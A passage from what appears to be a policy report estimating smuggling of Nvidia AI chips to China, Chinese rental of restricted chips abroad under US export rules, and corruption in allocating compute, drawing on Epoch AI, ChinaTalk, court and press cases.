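| 80% | 165,000 (12%) | 350,000 (23%) |

In the first column, smuggling is either a small addition to China's lawful supply or larger than all of it, depending on a number nobody has measured. Court verdicts would help settle *a* but do much less to settle *d*.

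Applying one detection rate to cases of such different sizes is also a problem. A rate of 25% implies that for every chip in a known case, three others went unnoticed. That is plausible for small brokers. For the Supermicro case, it would mean that undiscovered schemes moved three times as much capacity, or about 423,000 H100-equivalents if the full allegation is true. Schemes that big involve manufacturers, banks and warehouses, and are probably easier to notice than a few chips in a suitcase. If so, 25% is too low for most of the volume, so the estimate is too high.

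Smuggling cases can become public long after the government detects them. Epoch AI notes that a long time passed between the government's hold on shipments to Supermicro's customer and the indictment that made the allegations public. Other large investigations could be under way but not yet public. The government says it has charged seventeen defendants in six separate semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, but that count would not include investigations without charges.

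### Counting the dealers

Epoch AI's second estimate is based on dealers in China, who have to advertise and so can be found by reporters. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then divides by the share of smuggled chips that pass through dealers (median 82%). The rest would go directly to users who arrange their own imports.

The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale, about 75 dealers and 1,565 chips each, give a total of roughly 118,000 chips, or 144,000 including those that bypass dealers. The lowest values give fewer than 8,000 chips and the highest give 1.8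 million. Such extremes are unlikely in Epoch's simulation because it draws a separate volume for each dealer, so large and small volumes partly cancel out.

The count for 2025 is less certain, at 20 to 200 dealers, because fewer reporters counted them that year. Epoch AI also raises the upper bound on sales for the months when the US government had stopped sales of the H20, because one dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

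Multiplying the number of dealers by their sales can overstate the trade, because a shop that claims to have chips may have none, and a server that passes through three brokers on its way to a user is counted three times. Some of the largest sellers may avoid reporters, however, which would make the estimate too low. The dealer estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

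### Why the blended figure is higher than expected

Both methods estimate the same quantity, since every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful channel and reach a user in China. Epoch AI therefore averages them, giving more weight to the one based on diversion cases, and estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

A weighted average of 530,000 and 700,000 that favours the first should be below 615,000. The result is higher because Epoch AI averages individual random draws from the two estimates, and both have a long tail of very high values. For example, suppose each of two estimates is equally likely to be 2, 5 or 20. The median of each is 5, but averaging a random draw from each gives a median of 11, because a single 20 is enough to pull an average up.

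Averaging also narrows the interval, which is harder to justify because it assumes that errors in the two estimates often offset each other. But five of the cases appear in both of Epoch AI's lists, and the $1 billion of sales that the Financial Times reported may include servers from the Supermicro case. Since nobody knows which method is better, it seems more honest to take each draw from one estimate or the other. The median would then fall between 530,000 and 700,000, and the interval would be wider.

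The blended estimate still depends on the detection rate. Averaging the dealer figure equally with the diversion figures in the table's first column gives about 1 million at a detection rate of 10% and about 430,000 at 80%.

### Two other estimates with the same roots

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the China-focused publication ChinaTalk, projected their estimate through 2025. Epoch AI compares its own medians with both estimates. The table gives the 90% intervals in brackets.

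| Period | Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Total | ChinaTalk | 378,000 (191,000 to 1 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
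| Total | Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's estimate of the total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 47% higher in compute, because it includes a larger share of newer chips. Epoch assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times' reporting both support this assumption.

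The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because all three depend on the same few newspaper investigations from 2024. ChinaTalk's figure includes the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's dealer estimate uses CNAS's ranges for the number of dealers in 2024 and their usual sales. If the reporters counted the same stock several times, all three estimates are too high. Epoch AI's diversion cases are the most independent evidence, but most of their volume comes from the two disputed cases.

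### Chinese and Malaysian trade records

Customs records provide separate evidence. The exporting and importing countries both record a shipment, so a large mismatch may mean that somebody lied to one of them. A smuggler in Malaysia has reason to hide a shipment of Nvidia servers from the local authorities, who may be cooperating with Washington. The importer has less reason to hide it from Chinese customs, since breaking an American export rule is not a crime in China.

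Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI describes the $3.2 billion difference as "consistent with" smuggling on that scale.

It is also consistent with lawful trade. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Singapore or Hong Kong, who sells it on to China, Malaysia may record an export to the distributor's location while China records an import from Malaysia. Both records are accurate, and the trade breaks no export controls if the server contains no restricted chips. One customs service may also classify the machine as a server and the other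 as computer parts. Goods that pass through a free-trade zone may be missing from one set of records.

Differences in timing and valuation are less plausible explanations. A sixfold gap over two years can't be explained by shipments that leave in December, arrive in January and are therefore recorded in different years. Importers, unlike exporters, usually include freight and insurance in the value, but this adds a modest percentage at most.

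More trade records could help distinguish smuggling from rerouting. If Malaysia's recorded server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong rose by about $3 billion in the same period, distributors are probably the explanation, and if they didn't, smuggling becomes more likely. The value per kilogram would also help, because a server with eight B200s costs far more than an ordinary one of similar weight.

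If the whole gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of price to compute in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. This is less than a third of Epoch AI's median, but it covers only one route and only goods that entered China openly. It can't be added to the other estimates, because Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia and any chips it diverted may account for part of the same gap.

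### Does smuggling defeat the controls?

A fair test of the controls is how much compute China would have if they did not exist, or if smugglers could not get round them. Some politicians instead treat any leak as a failure. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang's hearing that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". By this standard the controls have failed, since even the lowest estimates leave tens of thousands of chips in China, but so has almost every customs law.

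Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 and 3% of the world's, which implies a world total of about 22 million. Epoch AI's newer analysis of customs records puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States, or nearly 16 million of that total. America would then have about 13 times as much compute as China without smuggling and 8 or 9 times as much with it. At the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, the ratio would still be between 5 and 6. On these estimates, smuggling reduced America's lead but did not remove it. The ratios are rough because the 72% also covers sales in 2026.

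The case for a deeper failure rests on which chips the smugglers moved. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, which Epoch AI equates to only 220,000 H100s, or about $82,000 per H100-equivalent. The Supermicro servers cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. A Chinese buyer who paid a smuggler twice the manufacturer's price would still have got more than twice as much computing power per dollar as from the lawful chip. This comparison understates the H20's value a little, because the chip has a lot of memory for its speed and so runs trained models better than the measure suggests. Controls that leave buyers such a poor lawful option give them a strong reason to smuggle, and Epoch AI thinks tighter rules partly explain the growth in smuggling from 2024 to 2025.

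Price evidence on whether the controls worked is mixed. The premium of about 10% on a B300 server in late 2025 is what one would expect if smuggling had defeated them. The much larger premium a year later shows that smugglers were no longer meeting demand at anything near the ordinary price. It doesn't prove that less was getting through, because demand had also grown.

The answer also depends on whom the controls are meant to stop. A company training a leading model needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, which are hard to assemble from lots of a few hundred bought through dozens of brokers. A weapons laboratory may need far fewer. The purchases that C4ADS found at Chinese universities and research institutes totaled only 56 chips, and prosecutors say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the military. Smuggling on the scale of these estimates probably only slightly weakens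 the controls as a limit on China's total compute, but the controls may hardly work at all against a particular laboratory with money and patience.

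## Renting restricted chips abroad

A Chinese company that is not allowed to import an Nvidia B200 can rent one in Malaysia, Japan or the United States. American law allowed almost all such rentals until November 2026, and it still allows some. When BIS issued its November rule, it suggested that the rentals had defeated the purpose of the controls, but this is disputed. Less than three weeks after the rule, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that remote access had been "a feature of the last policy" and not a loophole (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*).

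Huang has a commercial interest in selling the chips, but *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment before the rule came out, gives some support to Huang's claim. Tan suggests that Washington may have deliberately left the rentals alone to monitor Chinese firms, protect American companies' sales and keep a threat it could use later. If so, it is hard to argue that the rentals defeated the purpose of the controls.

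### How a rental works

The provider installs, powers and maintains the chips. The customer gets login details, uploads data and programs, and downloads the results, which may include a complete trained model. Contracts run from an hour to several years. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used about 2,300 chips of the same Blackwell generation in an Indonesian data centre.

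These companies can't easily avoid renting by building their own data centres in Malaysia or Indonesia. A company headquartered in China needs a licence to buy advanced chips even there, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

### What location, nationality and purpose change

Export law traditionally applied to the movement of goods, so no export took place when a customer in Shanghai logged in to a chip in another country. BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Epoch AI could therefore call such rentals generally permitted.

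The November rule narrows that position by requiring a licence for the hardware when Chinese use exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s or 300 B200s. INF Tech's rental would be more than seven times the threshold and Tencent's about fifty times.

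The customer's nationality depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The rule applies to China, Macau and other places under an American arms embargo. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing group therefore counts as Chinese, regardless of who uses the chips.

The restrictions on a rental depend partly on its purpose. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Sanctions and older restrictions on uses such as weapons work can apply no matter how few chips the customer rents.

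The chip's location still matters, because the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. Tan explains that BIS has little power there, since a sale to an American company for use in America is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate these rentals by redefining exports to include remote access, but BIS would still have to write the rules. An earlier version of the bill passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate, and the House had passed a revised version by May 2026.

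Proposals to make cloud companies identify their customers have also moved slowly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. In April 2026 Aqib Zakaria, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, was still calling on the department to implement this. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, is less demanding and would let providers report suspected misuse to the department voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The strictest existing duty is in BIS's January 2026 policy on chip licences, which requires identity checks to prevent unauthorised remote access to the licensed chips.

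### When a rental becomes illicit

The deals described above were made openly, and there is little public evidence of deception in compute rental. But the rules are fairly clear about what would be illicit.

A company under sanctions might sign the lease through an unsanctioned shell company. An unsanctioned tenant might use the chips for forbidden work. Either might lie about who the user is, which is a breach of contract and probably fraud, and becomes an export offence if the lie appears in a licence application. A legitimate tenant might also sublet without permission, which is a grey-market trade if the subtenant could have rented the chips openly and a black-market one if the subtenant is under sanctions.

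A landlord who knows about any of this shares the blame, and American export rules treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A landlord who was careful but was still fooled is usually not to blame.

A rental can also become illegal after it starts. Morrison Foerster say the November rule covers later changes in how chips are used, even by someone who had no part in the original sale. After the 90-day grace period, data centres that still serve Chinese customers above the threshold without a licence "face future export restrictions", so the stated penalty is mainly the loss of new chips.

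### One data centre and two resellers

Suppose an investment fund owns 2,000 B200s in Johor, Malaysia. An operator runs them and leases blocks of chips to two resellers. The first reseller rents 200 chips to the overseas branch of a Shenzhen games company, and the branch is open about who its parent is. The second rents 200 to a new Singapore company that says it designs medicines but is a front for a Chinese company under American sanctions.

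| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Purchase papers, serial numbers, rent from the operator | The resellers' customers |
| Operator | The machines, their power use and network traffic, its contracts with the resellers | Who the final users are |
| Reseller | Its customers' documents, payments, login addresses and number of chips | Who stands behind a customer, and the other reseller's customers |
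| Final user | Its own owners and purpose | Often, who owns the chips |

The two customers each have about 8 million units of processing performance, which is below the threshold, but together they have 16 million. Neither reseller can discover this alone. The operator could add the figures if both resellers told it about their customers, but the second reseller believes its customer is a Singaporean drug company. So the operator counts 8 million and concludes it needs no licence. It has probably not broken the November rule, because it didn't know. The front company is breaking the law however few chips it uses.

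The second reseller has the best chance of finding out. It can ask for ownership records, see which bank account pays the bills and consider whether the order suits the business. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, 200 chips cost about $7 million a year, which is a lot for a company with two employees and no products, but many honest AI start-ups also fit that description. A nominee owner with good papers may also pass these checks, and a check at signing can't reveal a subtenant who arrives six months later. Data from the machines may suggest what kind of work is running, but not who it is for.

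Identity checks are still more promising here than for AI accounts, because there are fewer customers and each spends far more. A $20,000 investigation would cost 0.3% of this customer's first-year rent. Getting the results to the operator is harder, since a reseller has good commercial reasons not to hand over its customer list. Resellers could instead report to a regulator, which would add up the figures for each site.

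### Which governments can give the operators orders

A government can claim authority over its own companies even when they operate abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much reach this gives the United States, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024 on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the country. Projects operated by American companies made up 18% of the total but 48% of the investment value, and 56% of the value of projects with a reported AI use. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the investment value, which is probably an underestimate because little is public about data centres in China.

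Richardson and colleagues calculate that American law may reach about 76% of the world's compute (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48), using an outside estimate that 54% of it is in the United States. The calculation uses investment as a proxy for compute. If American companies ran all the projects with no identified operator, which made up 36% of the value, the share would be 93%. Better information about China could bring it below 76%.

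The power to give an operator orders is also less useful if the operator doesn't know who its users are. The list of American operators includes Equinix, which mainly leases space and power to other companies and may know as little about final users as the operator in Johor. Tencent's Japanese provider would be outside this authority altogether. The November rule can still apply to such a provider through its chips, because every AI project in the study that disclosed its GPUs used American designs. According to Stan, BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and new licence rules on countries that tolerate evasion.

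### How much Chinese companies rent

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. The leading American AI labs use about 5 million of these. That deduction is large because OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*). A further adjustment for smaller chip buyers leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent.

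That is an upper bound, because Chinese use could reach it only if every other customer left. King's lower bound, based on reported Chinese rentals, is 670,000, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

Zakaria's estimate is higher, at 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. He assigned a range to each known project, added an allowance for undiscovered ones and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. The largest uncertainty came from a cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle. He also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would tell him.

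Nick Corvino's analysis for ChinaTalk provides a rough check by estimating how much compute China's AI industry needs. His total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is almost exactly the same as Zakaria's. Subtracting the 1.8 million that Zakaria places inside China leaves about 1 million for rentals. But a 20% error in Corvino's total would change that remainder by more than half, and he accepts that both he and Zakaria could be wrong.

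A newer report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that American data centres provide about 13% of China's remote access. According to Rogelberg, the report attributes most of this to ByteDance and projects that the company will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026, or around 150,000 H100-equivalents. If ByteDance's share is between half and all of the American portion, China's remote access totals 1.2 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This range depends on the ByteDance figure, which could be anywhere from 10,000 to 200,000 chips.

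Renting therefore probably gives Chinese companies at least as much compute as smuggling, for which Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000. They also seem able to use rented chips for large-scale training. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia. Zakaria doubts that such training is possible because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the delay matters between chips working on the same job, which are in the same building, and much less between the building and the engineers. One reader of Zakaria's article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

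### Should the law treat rental like export?

The argument for restricting rentals too is that Washington restricts chips because of the computing they can do, and a remote customer gets the same computing. It is therefore odd to seize a few hundred chips at an airport while letting Tencent rent 15,000 in Japan. Huang himself told senators that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. Tan makes an exception for uses that need the hardware physically present, such as autonomous weapons, but training a leading model is not one of them.

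Huang's "largely" obscures one big difference. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen works until it wears out, but the owner of a rented chip can cut off access in an afternoon. Rentals therefore leave Chinese companies dependent on suppliers that Washington can influence, which is the best argument for allowing them. But customers keep what they have already made, so cutting off a company that has trained and downloaded a model only prevents the next one. Tan adds that the United States can use the threat of a cutoff only once, and the November rule has now used up a good part of it.

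Rentals may also help American intelligence agencies, which can legally demand information about foreigners from American cloud companies. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries. If so, the agencies benefit least from the rentals that Chinese companies prefer.

Another objection is that customers will go elsewhere. Data centres in Southeast Asia could switch to Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork, but Chinese suppliers currently have few to export, so this is more of a worry for the 2030s than for next year. Chinese customers can move to American data centres much sooner. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign sites would encourage this, which is what the November rule does. American rents fell in the week after the announcement, so there was no sign of a rush, but large contracts take longer than that to arrange. Officials who mainly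 want to monitor Chinese developers might welcome the move, but it would defeat much of the rule's purpose for those who want China to have less compute. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, still expected in early December that big Chinese cloud companies would double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029.

China could also retaliate. When the United States extended its controls to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted rare earth exports, and both sides then suspended their measures.

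The burden on lawful users depends on how the checks work. A threshold of 300 B200s appears to spare small customers, but the operator in Johor can't tell whether it has passed the threshold without asking all of them. It would be sensible to ask every customer to name its ultimate parent and investigate only the large customers, which is close to Tan's suggestion of audits above a certain amount of compute. Most customers would then only have to answer one question. A front company that wanted a dozen chips would probably get through, which would add little to China's total compute but could be a serious problem if the real user were a weapons laboratory.

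## Corrupt allocation: bribery and abuse by those who hand out compute

Officials and managers can give some compute to whomever they choose, at a price well below what others would pay. Allocation is corrupt when they award this compute, or a permit or licence needed to obtain it, in return for a private benefit. No court appears to have convicted anyone of paying or taking a bribe for AI compute. The reasons to expect such bribes come from economic theory and from cases about cryptocurrency mining, tax and chip exports, some of which are much more relevant than others.

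### Four kinds of abuse

In the simplest kind of corruption, an applicant pays an official to approve an application for compute. An official can also favour an associate, such as a former student or a cousin's company, without taking any money. The associate may return the favour years later, which is very hard to prove.

Someone who runs public machines can also put them to private use, for example by mining cryptocurrency at night. This requires no applicant, because the operator in effect allocates the compute to himself. Unlike an outside hijacker, he already has access.

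Finally, a company can obtain a subsidy by lying, for instance about how it will use its chips. This fits the definition least well, because the official who approves the subsidy may be honest. But the company still takes public money or compute meant for someone else, and a bribed official may approve a claim he knows is false.

### Who has something to sell

| Resource | Who decides | Why a favourable decision is valuable |
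|---|---|---|
| Time on a public supercomputer | Review committees and the centre's administrators | Researchers pay little or nothing for it |
| National GPU pools and compute vouchers | Ministries, agencies and their contractors | The state pays part of the bill |
| Export licences | Licensing officers | The seller can reach buyers who will pay far more |
| Grid connections and building permits | Utilities, planners and local politicians | A data centre earns nothing without them |
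| Scarce chips | Sales and compliance staff at manufacturers and distributors | The resale price can be several times the manufacturer's price |

A national GPU pool is a stock of chips that a government buys or leases and rents out cheaply to companies and researchers. A compute voucher pays part of a customer's bill at a commercial provider. Vouchers allow an additional fraud, in which an applicant and a provider collude to split the money without running any computation.

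Some people who allocate compute have much less choice over who gets it than others. If outside scientists score every application for supercomputer time, no single administrator can easily promise a result. But some centres also set aside hours that the director can award at short notice, and these would be easier to sell.

### Why cheap compute invites bribes

The argument that officials will sell compute assumes that the compute is priced below market value, so whoever gets it gains; that officials can choose who gets it; and that weak accountability makes it safe for them to sell that choice.

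The price gap matters only if the applicant can use the compute or resell it. An old public machine with a long queue may be worth little to a company, even for free. The gain is clearer with scarce chips. In October 2026 a B300 server cost about $2 million more in Shenzhen than in the United States, so an employee's decision to release one to the wrong buyer could be very valuable.

How much discretion an official has depends partly on how the rules are written. If they allow only one correct decision, he can't sell a different one without openly breaking them. He may still be able to sell a faster decision, though. A developer who faces a wait of several years for a grid connection might pay a lot to move up the queue, even if approval is certain.

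The premise about accountability is the hardest to assess from outside, because weak controls produce few recorded cases. Even if all three premises hold, many officials will never take a bribe, so the argument is a good guide to where corruption is likely but not to how common it is.

The economist Robert Klitgaard put similar ideas into a formula in *Controlling Corruption* (1988):

C = M + D − A

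where C is corruption, M monopoly, D discretion and A accountability. It is a memory aid, since nobody has units for any of the terms. Taken literally, it would also predict corruption wherever there is a monopoly, even if nobody has any discretion. Multiplying M by D would be closer to the truth.

An official who allocates compute from a public pool has a monopoly only on the discount, because rejected applicants can still rent from a commercial provider at the market price. A local electricity utility usually has a monopoly on the supply itself.

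### An award at a tenth of the market price

Suppose an official can award 100,000 chip-hours from a public pool that charges $0.40 an hour when the market price is $4. The winner pays $40,000 for compute that would otherwise cost $400,000, saving $360,000. A company would pay no more than that as a bribe, even if the hours are worth millions to it, because it could buy them openly for $400,000. A company barred from the open market by sanctions might pay more.

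If the official asks for $90,000, the company still pays only $130,000 in total. If discovery would cost him $1 million in salary, pension and fines, the bribe is worth taking on purely financial grounds when the chance of discovery is below 9%.

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in *Corruption* (1993), distinguish corruption without theft from corruption with theft. The example so far involves no theft, because the official passes the $40,000 fee on to the state and keeps only the bribe. With theft, he leaves the award off the books and keeps everything the company pays. If he charged $100,000, the company would save $30,000 and he would earn $10,000 more than before, while the state would lose its fee as well as the hours.

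Shleifer and Vishny expect corruption with theft to be more persistent because it can also benefit the buyer. Without theft, the buyer pays more than the official price and so has a reason to complain, though this reason is weaker for subsidised compute. A researcher who deserved the award and had to pay a bribe for it will be angry, but a company that would otherwise have paid $400,000 has no reason to complain.

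Their article also explains why a developer who needs permits from several corrupt officials may be worse off than one who needs approval from only one. Suppose 100 developers expect profits spread evenly between zero and $10 million. An official who controlled every permit would collect the most by asking for $5 million, which half the developers would pay, for a total of $250 million. If three officials each control one permit and set their bribes separately, each ignores the bribes the other two lose when his demand drives a developer away, and each asks for $2.5 million. Each developer then faces $7.5 million in bribes, only a quarter of them build, and the officials collect $187.5 million between them.

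### Two Chinese officials and cryptocurrency

The best-known story of an official misusing public compute is false, according to the authorities who investigated her. In August 2025, social media posts alleged that Jing Yaping, the former head of Guizhou province's big data agency, had mined 327 bitcoins on government servers. Asia Business Daily's *'Brazen Act'...Mined 55 Billion Won Worth of Bitcoin Using Government Servers* repeated the allegation and called it the first known case of its kind in China. *Discipline body refutes claims ex-official mined crypto* (Yang and Liu, 2025) reports that Guizhou's anti-corruption authorities called the claim false and said her case did not involve bitcoin. Yang and Liu's *落马官员挖出价值约1.5亿元比特币?* adds an official's explanation that social media accounts had generated the story with AI to attract traffic.

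The story was also technically doubtful, because ordinary government servers don't contain the specialized chips now needed to mine bitcoin profitably. Tom's Hardware's *$568 million of GPUs allegedly misused for crypto mining* explains the need for these chips in its report on another case.

A court sentenced Jing to ten years and nine months in prison for taking bribes in March 2026, fined her 1 million yuan and confiscated her illegal gains, according to GMT8 Press' *Guizhou Province Big Data Development and Management Bureau former deputy director-level cadre* (2026). Caixin's *Former Provincial Big Data Official Investigated for Corruption* (2025) reports that she was the second head of Guizhou's big data bureau to come under investigation in less than seven months. Someone in her position could probably have influenced who got public computing contracts, but her conviction alone does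 not show that anyone bribed her to get compute.

Xiao Yi's case involved computing, but the bribes were for other things. As Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, from 2017 to 2021, he helped cryptocurrency mining companies, and a court found that this had caused significant losses of state assets, according to ForkLog's *Former Jiangxi official Yi Xiao sentenced to life in prison for corruption*. Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023) puts his bribes at more than 125 million yuan, or $17.4 million. Caixin's *Senior Provincial Official Pleads Guilty to Graft and Flouting Crypto Ban* (2022) links the favours he did for others between 2008 and 2021 to construction contracts and promotions, and mentions the mining separately.

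The case is still a useful comparison, because AI data centres and mining operations both need land, electricity and official goodwill. But Xiao's support for mining broke national policy, which gave investigators an obvious reason to look at it. A local leader who favours an AI company may appear to be doing what the government wants.

### What the machines in Boden were used for

Northern Data, a German company that moved from cryptocurrency mining into AI computing, reportedly bought about 10,000 H100s for €400 million in 2023 without bearing roughly €100 million in value-added tax. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that prosecutors suspected the company of using these chips for mining. In September 2025, investigators searched premises in Frankfurt and in the Swedish cities of Boden and Luleå and arrested four people.

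The Energy Mag's *Swedish Tax Scrutiny Shadows Crypto Miners' Pivot to AI* explains that a business can usually reclaim the VAT on equipment it uses to make taxable sales. The Swedish tax agency says mining is not a sale, because the reward comes from a network rather than an identifiable customer, so a miner can't reclaim the tax. A company that sells AI computing to customers normally can. On these figures, a miner that falsely described its work as AI computing would gain a quarter of the price of its chips.

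The suspicion about the H100s is odd, since much cheaper chips are better for mining. The tax dispute also seems to be about more than those chips. According to Northern Data Group's *Annual Report 2025*, the disputed periods start in January 2021, about two years before the H100 purchase. The tax agency proposed to deny about 300 million kronor at one subsidiary and 218 million at another, including possible penalties. The total, about €48 million, is less than half of the €110 million that the European Public Prosecutor's Office is investigating. The company disputes the proposals and says it provided infrastructure and services to third parties.

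The final outcome of Northern Data's case is not known. The tax agency had made no final decision by 18 March 2026, and in August The Energy Mag described the criminal investigation as continuing, with no finding against the company. In September the agency ordered six companies in Boden to pay a total of nearly 540 million kronor, as IceNews' *Six crypto firms ordered to pay $56M in additional taxes in Sweden* (2026) also reports. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Sweden Targets Boden Crypto Miners with Extra Tax Bills*, the agency concluded that the companies had used elaborate corporate structures to hide mining and claim tax relief meant for ordinary data centres. Neither article names the six companies, so the bills don't show how Northern Data's case ended.

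In a similar dispute that has gone further, two Swedish subsidiaries of HIVE, another company moving from mining to AI, lost in two courts. HIVE set aside 822 million kronor to cover the tax, supplements and interest, and in July 2026 it applied for permission to appeal to Sweden's highest administrative court. HIVE argues that it sold computing power to identifiable customers, much as Northern Data does.

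No reports allege that any of these companies bribed an official. If the tax agency is right, the companies made false claims, but to obtain tax deductions rather than awards of compute. The disputes matter for AI because a government that subsidises chips for AI work would also have to check what the chips are doing. Data Center Dynamics' *18 data centers shut down in Sweden for illegal cryptomining* reports that the Swedish tax agency, in an investigation covering 2020 to 2023, found 18 data centres that had concealed cryptomining, and that the agency said a data centre's purpose was difficult to determine.

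### The release of B300 servers in Taiwan

The closest case to corrupt allocation of AI compute comes from Taiwan, where prosecutors charged nine people on 24 August 2026. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) says the defendants include several senior managers from local branches of international companies. One is an Nvidia manager named Chang, a different person from the Supermicro sales manager in the American case. Prosecutors called him the "key figure" responsible for "authorizing the release of the B300 GPUs", according to Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

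The prosecutors allege that the defendants ordered 130 B300 servers from Supermicro, using documents that falsely stated the machines would stay at a rented site in Taiwan. Seventy-four reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Customs officials stopped the other 56. In April 2026 a B300 server cost about $450,000 more in China than in America, a difference of some $33 million for 74 servers, before costs. The defendants may have sold them at other prices.

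Taipei Times (2026) reports that eight of the nine defendants face charges of breach of trust and forgery, and that the ninth faces a charge in a related case about money siphoned from a distributor. The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) adds that three defendants also face embezzlement charges. The reported charges do not include bribery, and an employee can commit breach of trust without being paid to do it. Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for Chang and three others, but no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

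Sellers had rules that should have prevented this. According to the Associated Press, company staff must visit any customer who orders more than eight high-end AI servers, and this order was for 130. If the allegations are true, the checks failed because employees who knew the procedures helped the buyers get around them. The customs officials had no such connection to the sale, which may be why they noticed irregularities. Supermicro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees.

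### Why there may be no proven bribe

The lack of convictions for bribery over AI compute is weak evidence that it is rare. Large public programmes for AI chips are recent, and Xiao took bribes for thirteen years before his case reached a court. Both sides of a bribe usually benefit, and the applicants who lose may never learn why. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about misconduct by their own employees.

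Caixin's *Court Sounds Alarm About Corruption in Big Tech* (2025) describes corruption in the wider internet industry. It reports that the court in Haidian, a Beijing district with many internet companies, handled 127 criminal cases over four years, involving more than 300 million yuan. In one case, a catering supervisor at ByteDance took over 10 million yuan from food suppliers. In another, a manager at a short-video platform took 3 million yuan from the streamers he managed. The court warned that many companies deal with such cases internally to avoid legal costs and bad publicity.

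None of these cases is known to involve compute. But an employee who decides which team or customer gets scarce chips can offer a briber at least as much as a catering supervisor can, and it would be surprising if nobody ever tried to bribe such an employee.

### How auditors could find a sold award

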